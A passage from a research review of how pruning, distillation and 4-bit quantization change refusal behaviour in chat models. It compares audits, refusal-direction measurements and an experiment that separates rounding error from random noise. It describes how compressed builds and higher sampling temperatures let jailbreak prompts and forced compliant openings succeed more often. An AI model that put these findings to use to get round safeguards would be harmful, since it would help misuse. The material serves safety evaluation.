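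Later pruning methods consider safety when selecting which weights to remove. In *Pruning Unsafe Tickets* (2026), a step-by-step search reduced unsafe replies to about 4% in two Mistral models, with moderate over-refusal. Removing 3% of the weights uniformly in one pass improved safety only modestly and made the model much less useful.

### What happens to the refusal direction

To explain why pruning harms safety more than quantization does, Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*, measured the refusal direction before and after compression. They used Arditi and colleagues' method on Llama-2 7B Chat and Llama-3 8B Instruct. In every compressed model, a single direction still controlled refusal. They compared the old direction r with the new one r′ by cosine similarity,

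cos(r, r′) = (r · r′) / (‖r‖ ‖r′‖)

which is 1 if the two point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular.

| Compression | Llama-2 7B | Llama-3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit (LLM.int8) | 0.996 | 0.990 |
| AWQ | 0.996 | 0.994 |
| Wanda, general sample text | 0.539 | 0.902 |
| Wanda, sample text of refusals | 0.351 | 0.732 |
| Magnitude pruning | 0.337 | – |

Quantization left the refusal direction almost unchanged. Chhabra and Khalili give a compression rate of 50% for every method, which would mean that AWQ ran at 8 bits instead of its usual 4. If so, the result may not hold for 4-bit models.

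The low similarity values for pruning probably overstate how far the direction rotated. Pruning usually changed the layer and token position at which the direction controlled refusal best, so most of the pruned models' similarities compare vectors from different places in the model. In the one pruned build where the layer and position stayed the same, Llama-3 with general sample text, the similarity was 0.902.

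A larger change in direction also did not reliably mean weaker refusals. On 100 harmful requests without any attack, Llama-2 failed to refuse 16% before pruning and 17% after pruning with Wanda, whichever sample text Chhabra and Khalili used. Magnitude pruning raised the figure to 60%, but they checked only for refusal phrases, so gibberish would count as a failure to refuse. They did not run these attacks on the quantized models, so their explanation of why quantization is safer relies on Hong and colleagues' results.

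Their comparison of sample texts is more informative about the cause of lost refusals. When they added strings designed to defeat safeguards, the original Llama-2 failed to refuse 9% of requests. This rose to 24% after pruning with general text from which they had removed safety-related prompts, but only to 13% after pruning with refusals as the sample. The corresponding rates for Llama-3 were 1%, 13% and 4%. The refusal sample came from the same benchmark as the test prompts, which may exaggerate its benefit. Still, the loss varied with the sample text, which is evidence against rarity in training being the only cause.

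Other research has located sparse sets of weights on which refusal depends. Refusal could therefore be fragile because it relies on few weights, so losing it after pruning would not establish that it was fragile because refusals were rare in training. But the evidence that refusal depends on few weights is mixed. *Mechanistically Interpreting Compression in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that refusal was widely distributed in a model that handles both images and text.

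### Pruned and distilled models in 2026

By 2026, quantization's advantage over pruning was well established for general ability but less clear for safety. *UNICOMP* (von Rad, Cao and Geiger, 2026) compared pruning, quantization and distillation, which trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one. The main tests used the instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. The table shows the percentage of the original model's score that each build kept. The pruned builds had 50% sparsity without the two-in-four pattern. AWQ and GPTQ used 4 bits, and SmoothQuant stores both weights and activations in 8 bits.

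| Build | Llama: knowledge | Llama: reasoning | Llama: safety | Qwen: knowledge | Qwen: reasoning | Qwen: safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wanda | 83.7 | 40.2 | 100.7 | 90.4 | 79.2 | 76.7 |
| SparseGPT | 85.5 | 47.5 | 100.9 | 93.4 | 76.5 | 78.3 |
| AWQ | 99.8 | 87.4 | 98.0 | 99.0 | 95.4 | 93.1 |
| GPTQ | 99.9 | 81.2 | 84.4 | 99.1 | 99.1 | 86.8 |
| SmoothQuant | 97.2 | 87.6 | 101.9 | 99.5 | 97.5 | 96.3 |
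| Distilled (Minitron-Width; Low-Rank Clone) | 95.1 | 61.4 | 84.2 | 91.9 | 57.3 | 71.9 |

In Llama, pruning cut the reasoning score by more than half but left the safety score intact, while GPTQ quantization lowered the safety score more than either pruning method did. In Qwen, pruning lowered safety more than any quantization method did. The strongest evidence that compression weakens safety selectively is the GPTQ build of Qwen, which kept 99% of its knowledge and reasoning but only 87% of its safety score. It also lost 9% of its instruction-following score and 28% of its fairness score.

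The safety score can rise even when a compressed model refuses fewer harmful requests. It averages the share of the original model's score that the compressed model keeps on three measures: resistance to jailbreaks, refusal of misuse, and avoidance of over-refusal. Suppose a model scores 80, 80 and 50 on these, and compression makes it more compliant, so that it scores 70, 70 and 65. The average share kept is then 101.7%.

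Across 17 combinations of model and method, von Rad and colleagues found almost no correlation between retained performance and retained safety (−0.04). With so few cases, the 95% interval extends nearly 0.5 on either side, so there could still be a moderate positive or negative correlation. The result supports their advice to test safety directly instead of inferring it from a knowledge benchmark.

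Removing whole layers has a clearer effect on refusals. *What Breaks and What Comes Back* (2026) reports that small models from several families refused 66–97% of unsafe prompts before layer pruning and 29–51% afterwards. After one Qwen model was pruned and retrained on data without safety examples, its refusal rate fell from 97% to 50% on unsafe prompts and from 51% to 6% on harmless ones. Both rates fell by about 46 points, so the model had become more compliant in general. Retraining that included safety examples brought back refusals of both unsafe and harmless prompts.

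The vision-language study also found that refusals changed sharply between 30% and 50% sparsity under Wanda pruning, while a 4-bit build preserved them better. Quantization also saves disk space. In von Rad and colleagues' tests, the 4-bit builds of Llama-3.1-8B took up 5.4 gigabytes, while the pruned model took up 15.0, the same as before pruning, because its files still stored the weights set to zero.

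Llama did lose some ability in other languages when quantized. The GPTQ build's English general-knowledge score stayed at 61.4%, but its average on a similar test in 14 languages fell from 56.0% to 49.3%. Von Rad and colleagues found no consistent extra loss in low-resource languages under any type of compression, though those tests measured knowledge, not refusals.

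## Two 2026 audits of refusals in quantized models that disagree

Two audits from June 2026 support nearly opposite advice about 4-bit chat models. Kadadekar found builds that refused far fewer harmful requests with no drop in measured quality. In *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment*, Prasad and Pal (2026) found that ordinary 4-bit quantization usually leaves safety unchanged or slightly improves it. Both audits tested only English, so they can help show whether refusals weaken earlier or more than other abilities, but not whether safeguards weaken more in some languages than in others.

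Results from 2024 were also mixed. *Stochastic Monkeys at Play* (2024) reports that 8-bit models kept their safety while 4-bit models tended to lose some, 10.5% for Llama 3. *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability* (Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2025) cites another 2024 study in which quantized models resisted complex jailbreaks better than the originals.

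### Fifty-one builds of six models

Kadadekar tested Llama-3.2 (1B and 3B), Qwen2.5 (1.5B and 7B), Phi-2 (2.7B) and Mistral-7B. Each model came in six or seven GGUF versions, down to Q2_K. Kadadekar also made 4-bit builds of all six models with GPTQ and of five with AWQ, for a total of 51 builds, including six baselines. The baseline was 16-bit for the four smaller models and 8-bit for the two 7B models, so the losses reported for the 7B models exclude any damage from the reduction from 16-bit to 8-bit.

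The main quality measure was BERTScore, which compares a model's answer with a reference answer by the similarity of their words in context. A build counts as "hidden danger" if it meets both of these conditions:

ΔQ ≥ −2 and ΔR ≤ −10

ΔQ is the change in BERTScore and ΔR is the change in refusal rate, both in percentage points from the baseline. The name reflects the risk that a developer who checks only quality would approve the build without noticing that it refuses less often.

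Nine builds met the definition, including seven of the 11 AWQ and GPTQ builds. A tenth build narrowly missed it on quality. The table gives the change in refusals as counted by keywords and as judged by another language model, Google's Gemma 3 12B.

| Model | Build | BERTScore | Refusals (keywords) | Refusals (judged) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | GPTQ | +8.5 | −68.2 | −44.3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | AWQ | +8.3 | −61.8 | −37.4 |
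| Phi-2 | GPTQ | +3.2 | −55.5 | −28.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | AWQ | −0.8 | −22.7 | −22.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | GPTQ | 0.0 | −20.9 | −21.8 |
| Mistral-7B | AWQ | −1.5 | −15.9 | – |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Q3_K_S | +1.0 | −13.6 | −3.6 |
| Mistral-7B | GPTQ | −0.3 | −12.3 | – |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Q2_K | +2.4 | −12.3 | −3.6 |
| Mistral-7B (near miss) | Q2_K | −2.1 | −11.4 | −8.4 |

The most extreme case was the GPTQ build of Llama-3.2-1B. Its quality scores rose by 8.5 points on BERTScore and 27.3 on ROUGE-L, which measures shared word sequences, but its refusal rate by keyword count fell from about 94% to 25%. A developer who checked only the quality scores would have thought the build was better than the original.

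The remaining four AWQ and GPTQ builds, all of Qwen models, also lost refusals. Their quality fell too, which is the only reason they did not receive the label, so an ordinary quality check might have caught them. None of the six builds in Q4_K_M, the most comparable GGUF format, changed its judged refusal rate by more than 2.73 percentage points. Every keyword figure in the audit is a multiple of 1/220, which implies 220 harmful prompts per build, so 2.73 points would be six prompts.

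### What the keyword count missed

The audit's most striking figure, the 68-point loss, is based on keyword matching. Chimeraforge's *Technical Report 142 v3* (2026) covers the same 51 builds, and its row-by-row results show that the hidden-danger label depends on keywords throughout. Keyword matching often misses refusals. Before any further compression, it counted 24% of the 8-bit Mistral's replies to harmful prompts as refusals, while the judge counted 91%.

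Compression can widen this gap by changing how a model words its refusals. In the Q2_K build of Llama-3.2-1B, the keyword count fell by 56.8 points and the judged rate by only 2.3. The build still refused nearly 98% of harmful prompts, but often in words not on the keyword list. In the Q4_K_M build of Llama-3.2-3B, the keyword count fell by 10 points and the judged rate did not change.

On the judged measure, the two GGUF builds in the hidden-danger group no longer reach the 10-point threshold. The Llama and Phi-2 builds made with AWQ or GPTQ still do, by a wide margin. Chimeraforge gives no separate judged figures for the two Mistral builds, but the largest judged changes in any AWQ or GPTQ build, 56.8 and 51.4 points, exceed those of all the smaller models, so they must belong to Mistral-7B or Qwen2.5-7B.

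Claude Sonnet 4 relabelled 11,470 of the replies and agreed with Gemma on 89.9% of them. Where they differed, Sonnet was mainly stricter, labelling as compliance some replies that Gemma had labelled partial refusals. The AWQ and GPTQ losses are therefore unlikely to result from one judge's labelling alone. No human checked the labels, though, so both judges could have made the same errors.

### Whether refusals fell first

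The GGUF builds compress the same model in steps, so they can test whether refusals weaken first. The table gives Chimeraforge's reported changes in judged refusals, along with the change in BERTScore at the most severe compression step.

| Model | Refusals, Q4_K_M | Refusals, Q3_K_S | Refusals, Q2_K | BERTScore, Q2_K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | −0.5 | −3.6 | −2.3 | −9.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | −0.2 |
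| Qwen2.5-1.5B | −1.4 | +1.8 | −8.9 | −14.2 |
| Phi-2 | +2.7 | +8.2 | +9.1 | +2.7 |
| Mistral-7B | +1.4 | −1.4 | −8.4 | −2.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.2 | +0.2 | −3.6 | +2.4 |

Refusals fell first only in Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, and Qwen's loss was about eight prompts. Llama-3.2-1B lost far more quality than refusals at Q2_K, Phi-2 refused more often, and Llama-3.2-3B refused every harmful prompt at every quantization level. The Q2_K figures are less certain than the rest because Kadadekar's paper gives the largest judged change at that level as 16.4 points, compared with 9.1 here.

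Kadadekar does not recommend Q4_K_M without testing, since one of the six builds, Phi-2's, failed a separate check. It failed because its truthfulness score changed by 11 points. The score rose, so this result is not evidence that Q4_K_M makes models less safe.

### Changed wording and four internal tests

Uncompressed models tend to refuse in a few stock phrases. Quantized builds that refused much less often, as measured by keyword matching, usually also became less uniform in how they worded refusals. In the GPTQ build of Llama-3.2-1B, the most common opening changed from "I can't assist with" to "I can't fulfill that". The share of refusals that used the most common opening fell by 33.5 percentage points, and refusals were 68 tokens longer on average.

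Across the 45 compressed builds, the change in refusal rate correlated at −0.78 with the change in the share of distinct openings. Kadadekar combined four such features into a score meant to show which builds need a safety test. The score placed 23 builds in a low-risk group and flagged all ten builds in the table of hidden-danger cases. But Kadadekar set its weights and cut-offs on those same builds. Refitting the weights with each build left out in turn gave the same result, but did not test the choice of features or cut-offs.

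The correlation is also partly circular, because a keyword count is more likely to miss a refusal with an unusual opening. Refusal openings drifted more in the Q2_K build of Llama-3.2-1B than in the GPTQ build, yet the Q2_K build kept nearly all its judged refusals. Changed wording may therefore indicate compression more than danger. The score also requires a developer to send harmful prompts and collect the refusals, so it saves little work compared with testing safety directly.

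Kadadekar also looked inside the AWQ and GPTQ builds and their 16-bit originals for signs that could identify hidden-danger builds without generating replies.

- The change in the model's uncertainty about the first token did not differ between hidden-danger builds and the others (p = 0.606).
- The refusal direction kept a cosine similarity above 0.97 with the original in every build, including those that lost the most refusals.
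- Changes in the model's confidence were almost unrelated to the drift in wording.
- Neurons that responded very differently to harmful and harmless prompts took on 1.39 times as much quantization error as other neurons, but equally so in hidden-danger builds and the rest.

With only 11 quantized builds, these tests could have missed a moderate signal. The neuron result may not show that safety is fragile, because Kadadekar selected those neurons for large differences in activation, and neurons with large activations may pick up more error whatever their function. The refusal-direction result agrees with Chhabra and Khalili's finding that quantization left that direction almost intact, and extends it to builds that are clearly 4-bit. Refusals can evidently weaken even when the direction is preserved.

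### Nine models at six temperatures

Prasad and Pal tested nine chat models from six families at 16 bits, at 8 bits with GPTQ and at 4 bits with AWQ. They ran each version at six temperatures from 0 to 1. At temperature 0, a model always picks the most probable next token, and at higher temperatures it picks less probable ones more often. They collected about 322,000 responses from 161 configurations, or roughly 2,000 each, and a panel of six models judged them.

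At 4 bits, the attack success rate stayed the same or fell in seven of the nine models. The clear exception was SmolLM3-3B, which already had the weakest safeguards of the nine at full precision. Its rate rose from 18.5% to 36.0%. Prasad and Pal conclude that standard 8-bit and 4-bit quantization can be reasonable for strongly aligned models.

They found that temperature posed a larger risk. Raising it in vulnerable models made the decision to comply or refuse much less stable, even where the average attack success rate changed little. Their measure of instability reached 53.0% at a temperature of 1. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports a similar pattern for the uncompressed Llama-3.1-8B, whose decisions flipped on 5.1% of prompts at temperature 0 and on 23.6% at temperature 1. A user who retries a request may eventually get an answer, even if the model refused that request in a single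 test.

Quantization and temperature did not systematically worsen each other's effects. Prasad and Pal's index of their combined effect ranged from −0.195 to +0.045, where a negative value means the two together did less harm than the sum of their separate effects. Kadadekar's use of temperature 0 throughout is therefore unlikely to explain why the audits disagree.

### A third audit with no consistent winner

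Kharinaev and colleagues evaluated 66 quantized variants and found that no method was consistently the safest. An earlier version of their study shows how much the ranking of methods can change between two models. It used 1,067 English prompts, selected because GPT-4o was likely to decline them and then filtered by hand. The table gives the share of replies that a judge model, Gemma 2 27B, considered safe. QUIK keeps some important weights at higher precision, and QuIP# rounds weights in groups instead of one at a time.

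| Version | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B v0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 93.1% | 84.8% |
| AWQ, 4-bit | 89.5% | 83.1% |
| QUIK, 4-bit | 93.3% | 76.4% |
| QuIP#, 4-bit | 84.4% | 79.5% |

QUIK was the safest 4-bit method for Llama and the least safe for Mistral. The losses, of up to nine points, are larger than chance would easily produce, but much smaller than most of those in Kadadekar's AWQ and GPTQ builds. Five linguists also rated the Llama replies, which makes this the best-checked of the three audits. They labelled 90.6% of the original model's replies and 90.8% of the QUIK build's replies safe, and the judge model agreed with human labels 92% of the time.

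### Why the audits might disagree

Both June audits used AWQ at 4 bits, so the choice of quantization method cannot fully explain their disagreement. Refusal rates, measured by keyword count, fell by at least 14 points in all five of Kadadekar's AWQ builds, whereas most of Prasad and Pal's nine became no easier to attack. The two studies used different models, and Kaya at first suspected that this alone might explain the disagreement, but an experiment later pointed to the specific rounding error in each build.

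A more basic weakness of Kadadekar's comparison is that the 11 AWQ and GPTQ builds ran in Transformers, a Python library, while the GGUF builds and all six baselines ran in Ollama, a program for running models locally. The measured change for those 11 builds therefore includes any effect of switching software, such as a difference in prompt formatting. Chimeraforge acknowledges that the switch may have contributed to the change.

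Several results fit that explanation. All 11 builds in Transformers lost refusals, while the 4-bit builds in Ollama hardly changed. ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with reference texts, rose by 27 points in one build and 18 in another, more than rounding the weights should cause. When Kadadekar compared the AWQ and GPTQ builds with 16-bit originals from the same source, the refusal direction barely differed. Kharinaev and colleagues' AWQ build of Mistral-7B lost only 1.7 points of safety, while refusals fell by 15.9 points in Kadadekar's, though the two may have used different releases of the model.

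Software cannot explain all of the results, because both 4-bit builds of Qwen2.5-1.5B ran in Transformers, yet judged refusals fell by 29.6 points in the GPTQ build and 16.4 points in the AWQ build. Running the 16-bit models in Transformers with the same prompts would show how much of the loss remains. Until someone does that, the seven AWQ and GPTQ cases are good evidence that those builds, as Kadadekar ran them, refused less than the baselines, but weaker evidence that rounding caused the drop.

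The quality of individual builds may matter too. Kadadekar made the AWQ and GPTQ files with AutoAWQ and AutoGPTQ, and such conversions can go wrong. A GPTQ build of Qwen2.5-3B that Kaya made with another tool assigned so little probability to ordinary replies that Kaya excluded it from the study, although the same procedure worked on Llama-3.2-3B. The calibration text probably contained few refusals, but this cannot explain the gap between formats, because the Q4_K_M builds were also made without safety prompts and kept their refusals.

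The two audits also measured different outcomes. Kadadekar counted refusals, and Prasad and Pal counted successful attacks, so a damaged build that rambles or repeats itself could lower the first count without raising the second. The AWQ and GPTQ builds of Llama-3.2-1B show signs of such damage. Chimeraforge's *Technical Report 125 v3* describes their higher quality scores as artefacts of degenerate output, with more repetition.

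### Small models and weak safeguards

The two audits would be easier to reconcile if quantization mainly harmed models that were very small or already unsafe. SmolLM3-3B fits this explanation. Its attack success rate rose from 18.5% to 36.0%, which multiplies the odds of a successful attack by about 2.5. The same change in odds would raise a well-protected model's rate from 2% to only 4.8%, so a weakly protected model shows a larger increase in percentage points even if quantization affects the odds equally in both. But an equal effect on every model cannot be the whole explanation, because the rate did not rise at all in most of the other models.

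Kadadekar's results do not show that models with weaker initial refusals lose more. According to the judge, both Llama models refused every harmful prompt before quantization, yet the refusal rates of their AWQ and GPTQ builds were 22 to 44 points lower. Phi-2, which initially refused only about 70%, lost 28 points under GPTQ, less than the 1B Llama. Size does not predict the losses either, since the judge found the largest ones in a 7B model. If the change of software caused much of the damage, though, these figures are weak evidence of which models are vulnerable to rounding.

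In Kharinaev and colleagues' results, Mistral, the model with weaker safeguards, lost an average of 5.2 points of safety over the three 4-bit methods, while Llama lost 4.0. Measured in log-odds, however, Llama lost slightly more. The case for weak safeguards as the main risk factor therefore rests largely on SmolLM3-3B. This evidence justifies particular care in testing weakly protected models, but it doesn't justify exempting strong ones.

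### Quality scores as a substitute for safety tests

Kadadekar's main conclusion is that good quality scores do not justify skipping a safety test. One argument for it is that, in all 36 pairings of a quality measure with a safety measure, better quality went with better safety in some models and with worse safety in others. This is close to what chance would produce. If the six correlations in a pairing were positive or negative at random, their signs would differ about 97% of the time, or in about 35 of the 36 pairings. The result is evidence against a dependable link between quality and safety, but it is not evidence that the link reverses between models.

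Another argument is that refusals changed by more points than BERTScore in 37 of the 45 compressed builds. This comparison means little, because the two are measured in different units and some of those builds refused more often than before. Kadadekar had more suitable tests of knowledge and science, MMLU and ARC, but did not compare their results with the lost refusals.

Llama-3.2-3B provides the best support for the conclusion. Its BERTScore fell by less than a point under AWQ and not at all under GPTQ, yet refusals fell by 21 to 23 points, whether scored by keywords or by the judge. Other quality scores did change in the GPTQ build, where ROUGE-L rose by 17.7 points and a measure of coherence rose by 12.1. A check for large changes in either direction would have flagged that build and both 4-bit builds of Llama-3.2-1B, all of which would have passed a check for falling scores alone.

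Other evidence supports the conclusion without relying on Kadadekar's comparison between programs. Von Rad and colleagues found almost no correlation between retained performance and retained safety in their compressed models. In *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou studied 11 models with 3.8 to 72 billion weights. They quantized the key-value cache, where a model stores intermediate results for earlier tokens, but not the weights. Mistral-7B lost 15.2% of its refusals while its perplexity rose by only 3%. The precision at which refusals began to collapse varied by four bits between model families.

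## An experiment that separates rounding error from random noise

In November 2026, Kaya compared rounding a model to 4 bits with adding random noise of the same size, partly to find out why audits such as Kadadekar's and Prasad and Pal's disagree. Both change almost every weight slightly. If refusal is so weakly learned that any disturbance weakens it, as the long-tail account suggests, the noise should weaken refusals about as much as rounding does. If only rounding changes refusals, the cause must be the pattern of the rounding error.

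The experiment used three small chat models: Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B. The main 4-bit builds simply rounded each weight to the nearest level, in groups of 64 and without calibration text. For each weight matrix W, the rounding error is

E = Ŵ − W

where Ŵ is the matrix that the build restores from its 4-bit file.

### Forced and free starts

Kaya tested refusals in two settings. In the forced start, the model received one of 562 harmful requests together with the first eight tokens of a compliant reply, and could continue the reply or refuse. These tokens came from a copy of the model with its refusal direction removed. Refusal is weakest once a reply has begun to comply, so any further weakening should be easiest to detect here.

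In the free start, the model received one of 400 prompts from WildJailbreak and wrote its own opening. WildJailbreak is a collection of harmful requests disguised with tactics people have tried on real chatbots. In both settings, the models always chose the most probable next token and stopped after 128 tokens. A larger model, Qwen2.5-14B, then judged whether the reply complied with the request.

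In every comparison, the build and the original answered the same prompts. Significance was assessed with McNemar's test, which uses only the prompts on which the two versions received different labels. If a build has no overall tendency, changes towards compliance and changes towards refusal should be equally common. Kaya fixed the main tests before collecting the data for them, but kept the plan in a private repository instead of a public registry.

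### Churn and net shift

Even 8-bit compression changed most replies. When Kaya ran the uncompressed Qwen2.5 and Llama models twice on 100 prompts, both runs produced identical text. The 8-bit builds predicted reference text almost as well as the originals, but they exactly reproduced only 8% of Qwen2.5's replies, 35% of Llama's and 7% of Qwen3's. Some of the judge's labels changed too. In the table, churn is the share of prompts whose label changed, and the net shift is the change in the rate of harmful replies, in percentage points.

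| Forced start | Churn, 8-bit | Net shift, 8-bit | Churn, 4-bit | Net shift, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 9.6% | +0.7 | 18.0% | +6.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 10.1% | −1.2 | 18.5% | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 3.0% | −1.2 | 8.0% | −1.6 |

None of the 8-bit net shifts differs significantly from zero. They serve as a null baseline for what happens under a disturbance too small to matter. A changed label on one prompt is therefore not evidence that quantization has damaged a safeguard.

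If f is the share of changed labels that moved towards harm, the two quantities are related by

net shift = churn × (2f − 1)

*Displacement Is Not Direction* (2026) splits changes in accuracy in the same way. In the 4-bit Llama build, 104 labels changed, 52 in each direction, so f is 0.5 and the net shift is zero. The 4-bit Qwen2.5 build had almost the same churn, with 101 changed labels, but 68 of them moved towards harm, so f is 0.67 and the net shift is 6.2 points towards harm.

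Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues had found this pattern in multiple-choice tests in *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024). Across six quantization schemes and seven tests, accuracy changed by at most 2%, while up to 13.6% of answers switched between right and wrong. This is surprising, because a random change should turn a right answer wrong more easily than it corrects a wrong one. Dutta and colleagues explain it by the gap in probability between a model's two most probable options. In Llama-2 70B Chat, the gap on a general-knowledge test averaged 0.76 when the answer was right and 0.43 when it was wrong. One 4-bit scheme changed 5.0% of that model's right answers and 13.2% of its wrong ones. Gains and losses roughly cancel because right answers are more numerous but less likely to change.

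The same can happen with safety measures. Hua, Lotfi and Chen (2026), in *Uncertainty Drives Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models*, found that after quantization, up to 21% of responses flipped between biased and unbiased while the overall bias score stayed the same.

### Two shifts in opposite directions

Under the forced start, only Qwen2.5 changed significantly at 4 bits. Its rate of harmful replies rose from 18.0% to 24.2%, an increase of 6.2 points (95% interval: 2.8 to 9.8).

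Kaya also labelled 800 replies from the three models by hand, in pairs, without seeing which version had produced which reply. The sample, weighted to represent all 562 prompts, included every pair in which the judge had labelled the two replies differently and 25 pairs from each group in which it had given both the same label. By Kaya's labels, the rise in Qwen2.5 was 19.4 points, with an interval of 6.0 to 33.4.

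Most of the gap between the two estimates probably comes from the 128-token limit, which cut off 85% of the 4-bit Qwen2.5 replies. Many of them opened with something like a refusal and had only begun to help when they were cut off. The judge tended to count a reply only if it contained harmful content, while Kaya also counted replies that had clearly begun to deliver it. With only one human annotator, it is impossible to tell how much the larger figure depends on that choice. The evidence that there was a rise is stronger than the evidence for its size, because a separate safety classifier, Llama Guard 3, also showed a rise (11.0 points).

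The free start gave a different result. The table shows the percentage-point changes at 4 bits, including those in refusals of harmless requests.

| Model | Jailbreak prompts answered | Harmless requests in jailbreak style refused | Plain harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | −2.3 | −1.0 | −6.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −10.3 | +5.7 | −0.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | +3.8 | −8.6 | +1.2 |

The 4-bit Llama build answered 34.8% of the jailbreak prompts, down from 45.0%. The labels changed on 67 prompts, 54 of them towards refusal. The 8-bit build's answer rate changed by only 1.3 points. The 4-bit build also refused 15.2% of harmless requests written like jailbreaks, up from 9.5%. It had become more likely to refuse anything in that style, with no sign that it had become better at recognising harm. The comparison on harmless requests was exploratory and covered 210 prompts, so it is less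 certain than the main result.

Qwen3 showed no significant shift in either setting after correction for multiple tests. On an earlier set of 200 jailbreak prompts, its 4-bit build had answered 10 percentage points more of the prompts than the original model. The difference was 3.8 points on the 400 new prompts, which shows that a result from one small prompt set can be misleading.

Qwen2.5 lost refusals and Llama gained them, but both changes depended on how the reply began. When Kaya forced replies to the free-start prompts to begin with "Sure, here is", neither model shifted significantly. Llama therefore shifted on those prompts only when it wrote its own opening, which fits the evidence that safety training acts mainly on a reply's first tokens.

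General damage to the models does not explain the shifts. At 4 bits, Llama had the largest free-start shift of the three models but the smallest loss of likelihood. It lost 0.038 nats per token, which lowers a token's typical probability by about 4%, while Qwen2.5 lost 0.144. MXFP4, another 4-bit format, reduced likelihood more than any other working build in all three models, but left Qwen2.5's forced-start rate almost unchanged.

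### Mirrored, shuffled and Gaussian errors

To separate the pattern of the rounding error from its size, Kaya built versions of Qwen2.5 and Llama that stored their weights in 16 bits but contained artificial errors:

- **Mirrored:** W − E, which reverses the sign of every error.
- **Shuffled:** the same error values, rearranged within each group of 64 weights.
- **Gaussian:** random noise from a bell curve, scaled so that each row of the matrix moves as far as it does under rounding.
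- **Rescaled:** W + aE, with a equal to ½ or 2.

As a check, a 16-bit version with the exact rounding error added (W + E) closely reproduced both shifts (+4.8 and −10.7 points). The next table gives the change in compliance rate, in percentage points, for the setting where each model had shifted.

| Version | Qwen2.5-3B, forced start | Llama-3.2-3B, free start |
|---|---|---|
| Real 4-bit build | +6.2 | −10.3 |
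| Mirrored error | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Shuffled errors | +2.7, −1.8, +0.9 | −7.3, −1.0, −6.0 |
| Gaussian errors | +2.0, +1.1, −2.5 | +6.5, +0.3, +0.8 |
| Average of the six random versions | +0.4 | −1.1 |
| Half the real error | +2.7 | −5.8 |
| Twice the real error | +10.7 | −17.8 |

On average, the random disturbances changed compliance by close to zero. If refusal were easier to break than to strengthen, most of them would make a model more compliant, and the average would be clearly positive. For Qwen2.5, the 95% interval runs from −2.1 to +2.8, which excludes a general loss of refusals as large as the real build's.

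The random versions of Qwen2.5 also lost between 0.138 and 0.180 nats of likelihood per token, about as much as the real build or somewhat more. Their general prediction worsened, but on average their refusals did not weaken. This contradicts the claim that refusals weaken before ordinary ability, at least for random errors of this size. The evidence on ability is limited, because Kaya measured likelihood on replies the original model had written, which favours the original, and ran no benchmark of knowledge or reasoning.

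The Llama results are less clear. Its three shuffled versions answered 4.8 points fewer prompts on average, nearly half the real shift, while the Gaussian versions answered 2.5 points more. The mirrored error also did not fully reverse the effect. The real and mirrored shifts average −3.3 points, up to a third of the real shift, which may reflect a general tendency of the model. MXFP4 also suggests such a tendency, because it cut Llama's compliance by 16.0 points even though its rounding error was almost unrelated to the default build's (a cosine similarity of 0.07).

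Llama may therefore tend to refuse more under errors that resemble rounding, though six random draws are too few to settle this. Such a tendency would be the opposite of what the long-tail account predicts.

### A change that a likelihood check would miss

The half-size error has the clearest practical implication, which is that refusal behaviour can change before a standard measure of general quality does. It made Llama comply with 5.8 points fewer jailbreak prompts (95% interval 2.2 to 9.2), while the loss of likelihood was only 0.005 nats per token, a rise in perplexity of about 0.5% that a developer would probably ignore. No common format produces this version. Llama happened to move towards refusal, while Qwen2.5 moved the other way, though not significantly.

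Other quantization methods did not reliably reproduce the shifts. AWQ raised Qwen2.5's forced-start rate by 4.8 points but left Llama's free-start rate about the same (+1.0). GPTQ lowered Llama's rate by 5.2 points. llama.cpp's Q4_K_M format did not significantly change either model's rate, in line with the small changes Kadadekar found in that format. It did change the labels on 15.8% of Qwen2.5's prompts and 11.5% of Llama's.

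The extra bits in Q4_K_M don't account for this. Its files averaged 5.00 bits per weight, the same as a nearest-level build with groups of 32, and that build raised Qwen2.5's rate by 4.1 points. Kaya ran Q4_K_M in different software, but compared it with an uncompressed model run in that same software. The uncompressed versions did not differ significantly between programs. *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (2026) reports that changing software at full precision generally altered fewer decisions than 8-bit quantization did.

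Two builds of one model at the same precision can therefore differ in safety because their rounding errors differ. This could explain part of the disagreement between the earlier audits. It also means a safety result for one 4-bit file does not transfer to another.

### A weak link with the refusal direction

Kaya then looked for the shifts inside the models. For each build, Kaya measured how far the activation at the start of the reply (or just after the forced tokens) pointed along the original model's refusal direction, as found by Arditi and colleagues' method. A lower projection should mean weaker refusal.

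At first, the results seem to fit. The projection fell by 0.80 in the 4-bit Qwen2.5 build and rose by 0.13 in its mirrored version. In Llama, it rose by 0.13 in the real build and fell by the same amount in the mirrored version.

Other builds did not fit the pattern. One Gaussian version of Qwen2.5 lowered the projection by 0.66, and MXFP4 lowered it by 0.61, but neither made the model clearly more compliant. In the free start, the default 4-bit build lowered it by 1.42 with no significant change in behaviour. Across 15 versions of Qwen2.5, the correlation between projection and compliance was −0.44 and not significant. In Llama it was −0.54 and barely significant, and the version with twice the real error had a lower projection than the original even though its compliance fell the most. Measuring this direction therefore cannot replace testing a build's replies.

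### The margin account

A rival explanation starts from how strongly the original model preferred to refuse each request. Let m be the margin by which it prefers a refusal to a compliant opening, so that it refuses when m is positive and answers when m is negative. If rounding adds noise with an average of zero and a standard deviation of σ, and the noise follows a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, the chance that a decision flips is

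P(flip) = Φ(−|m| / σ)

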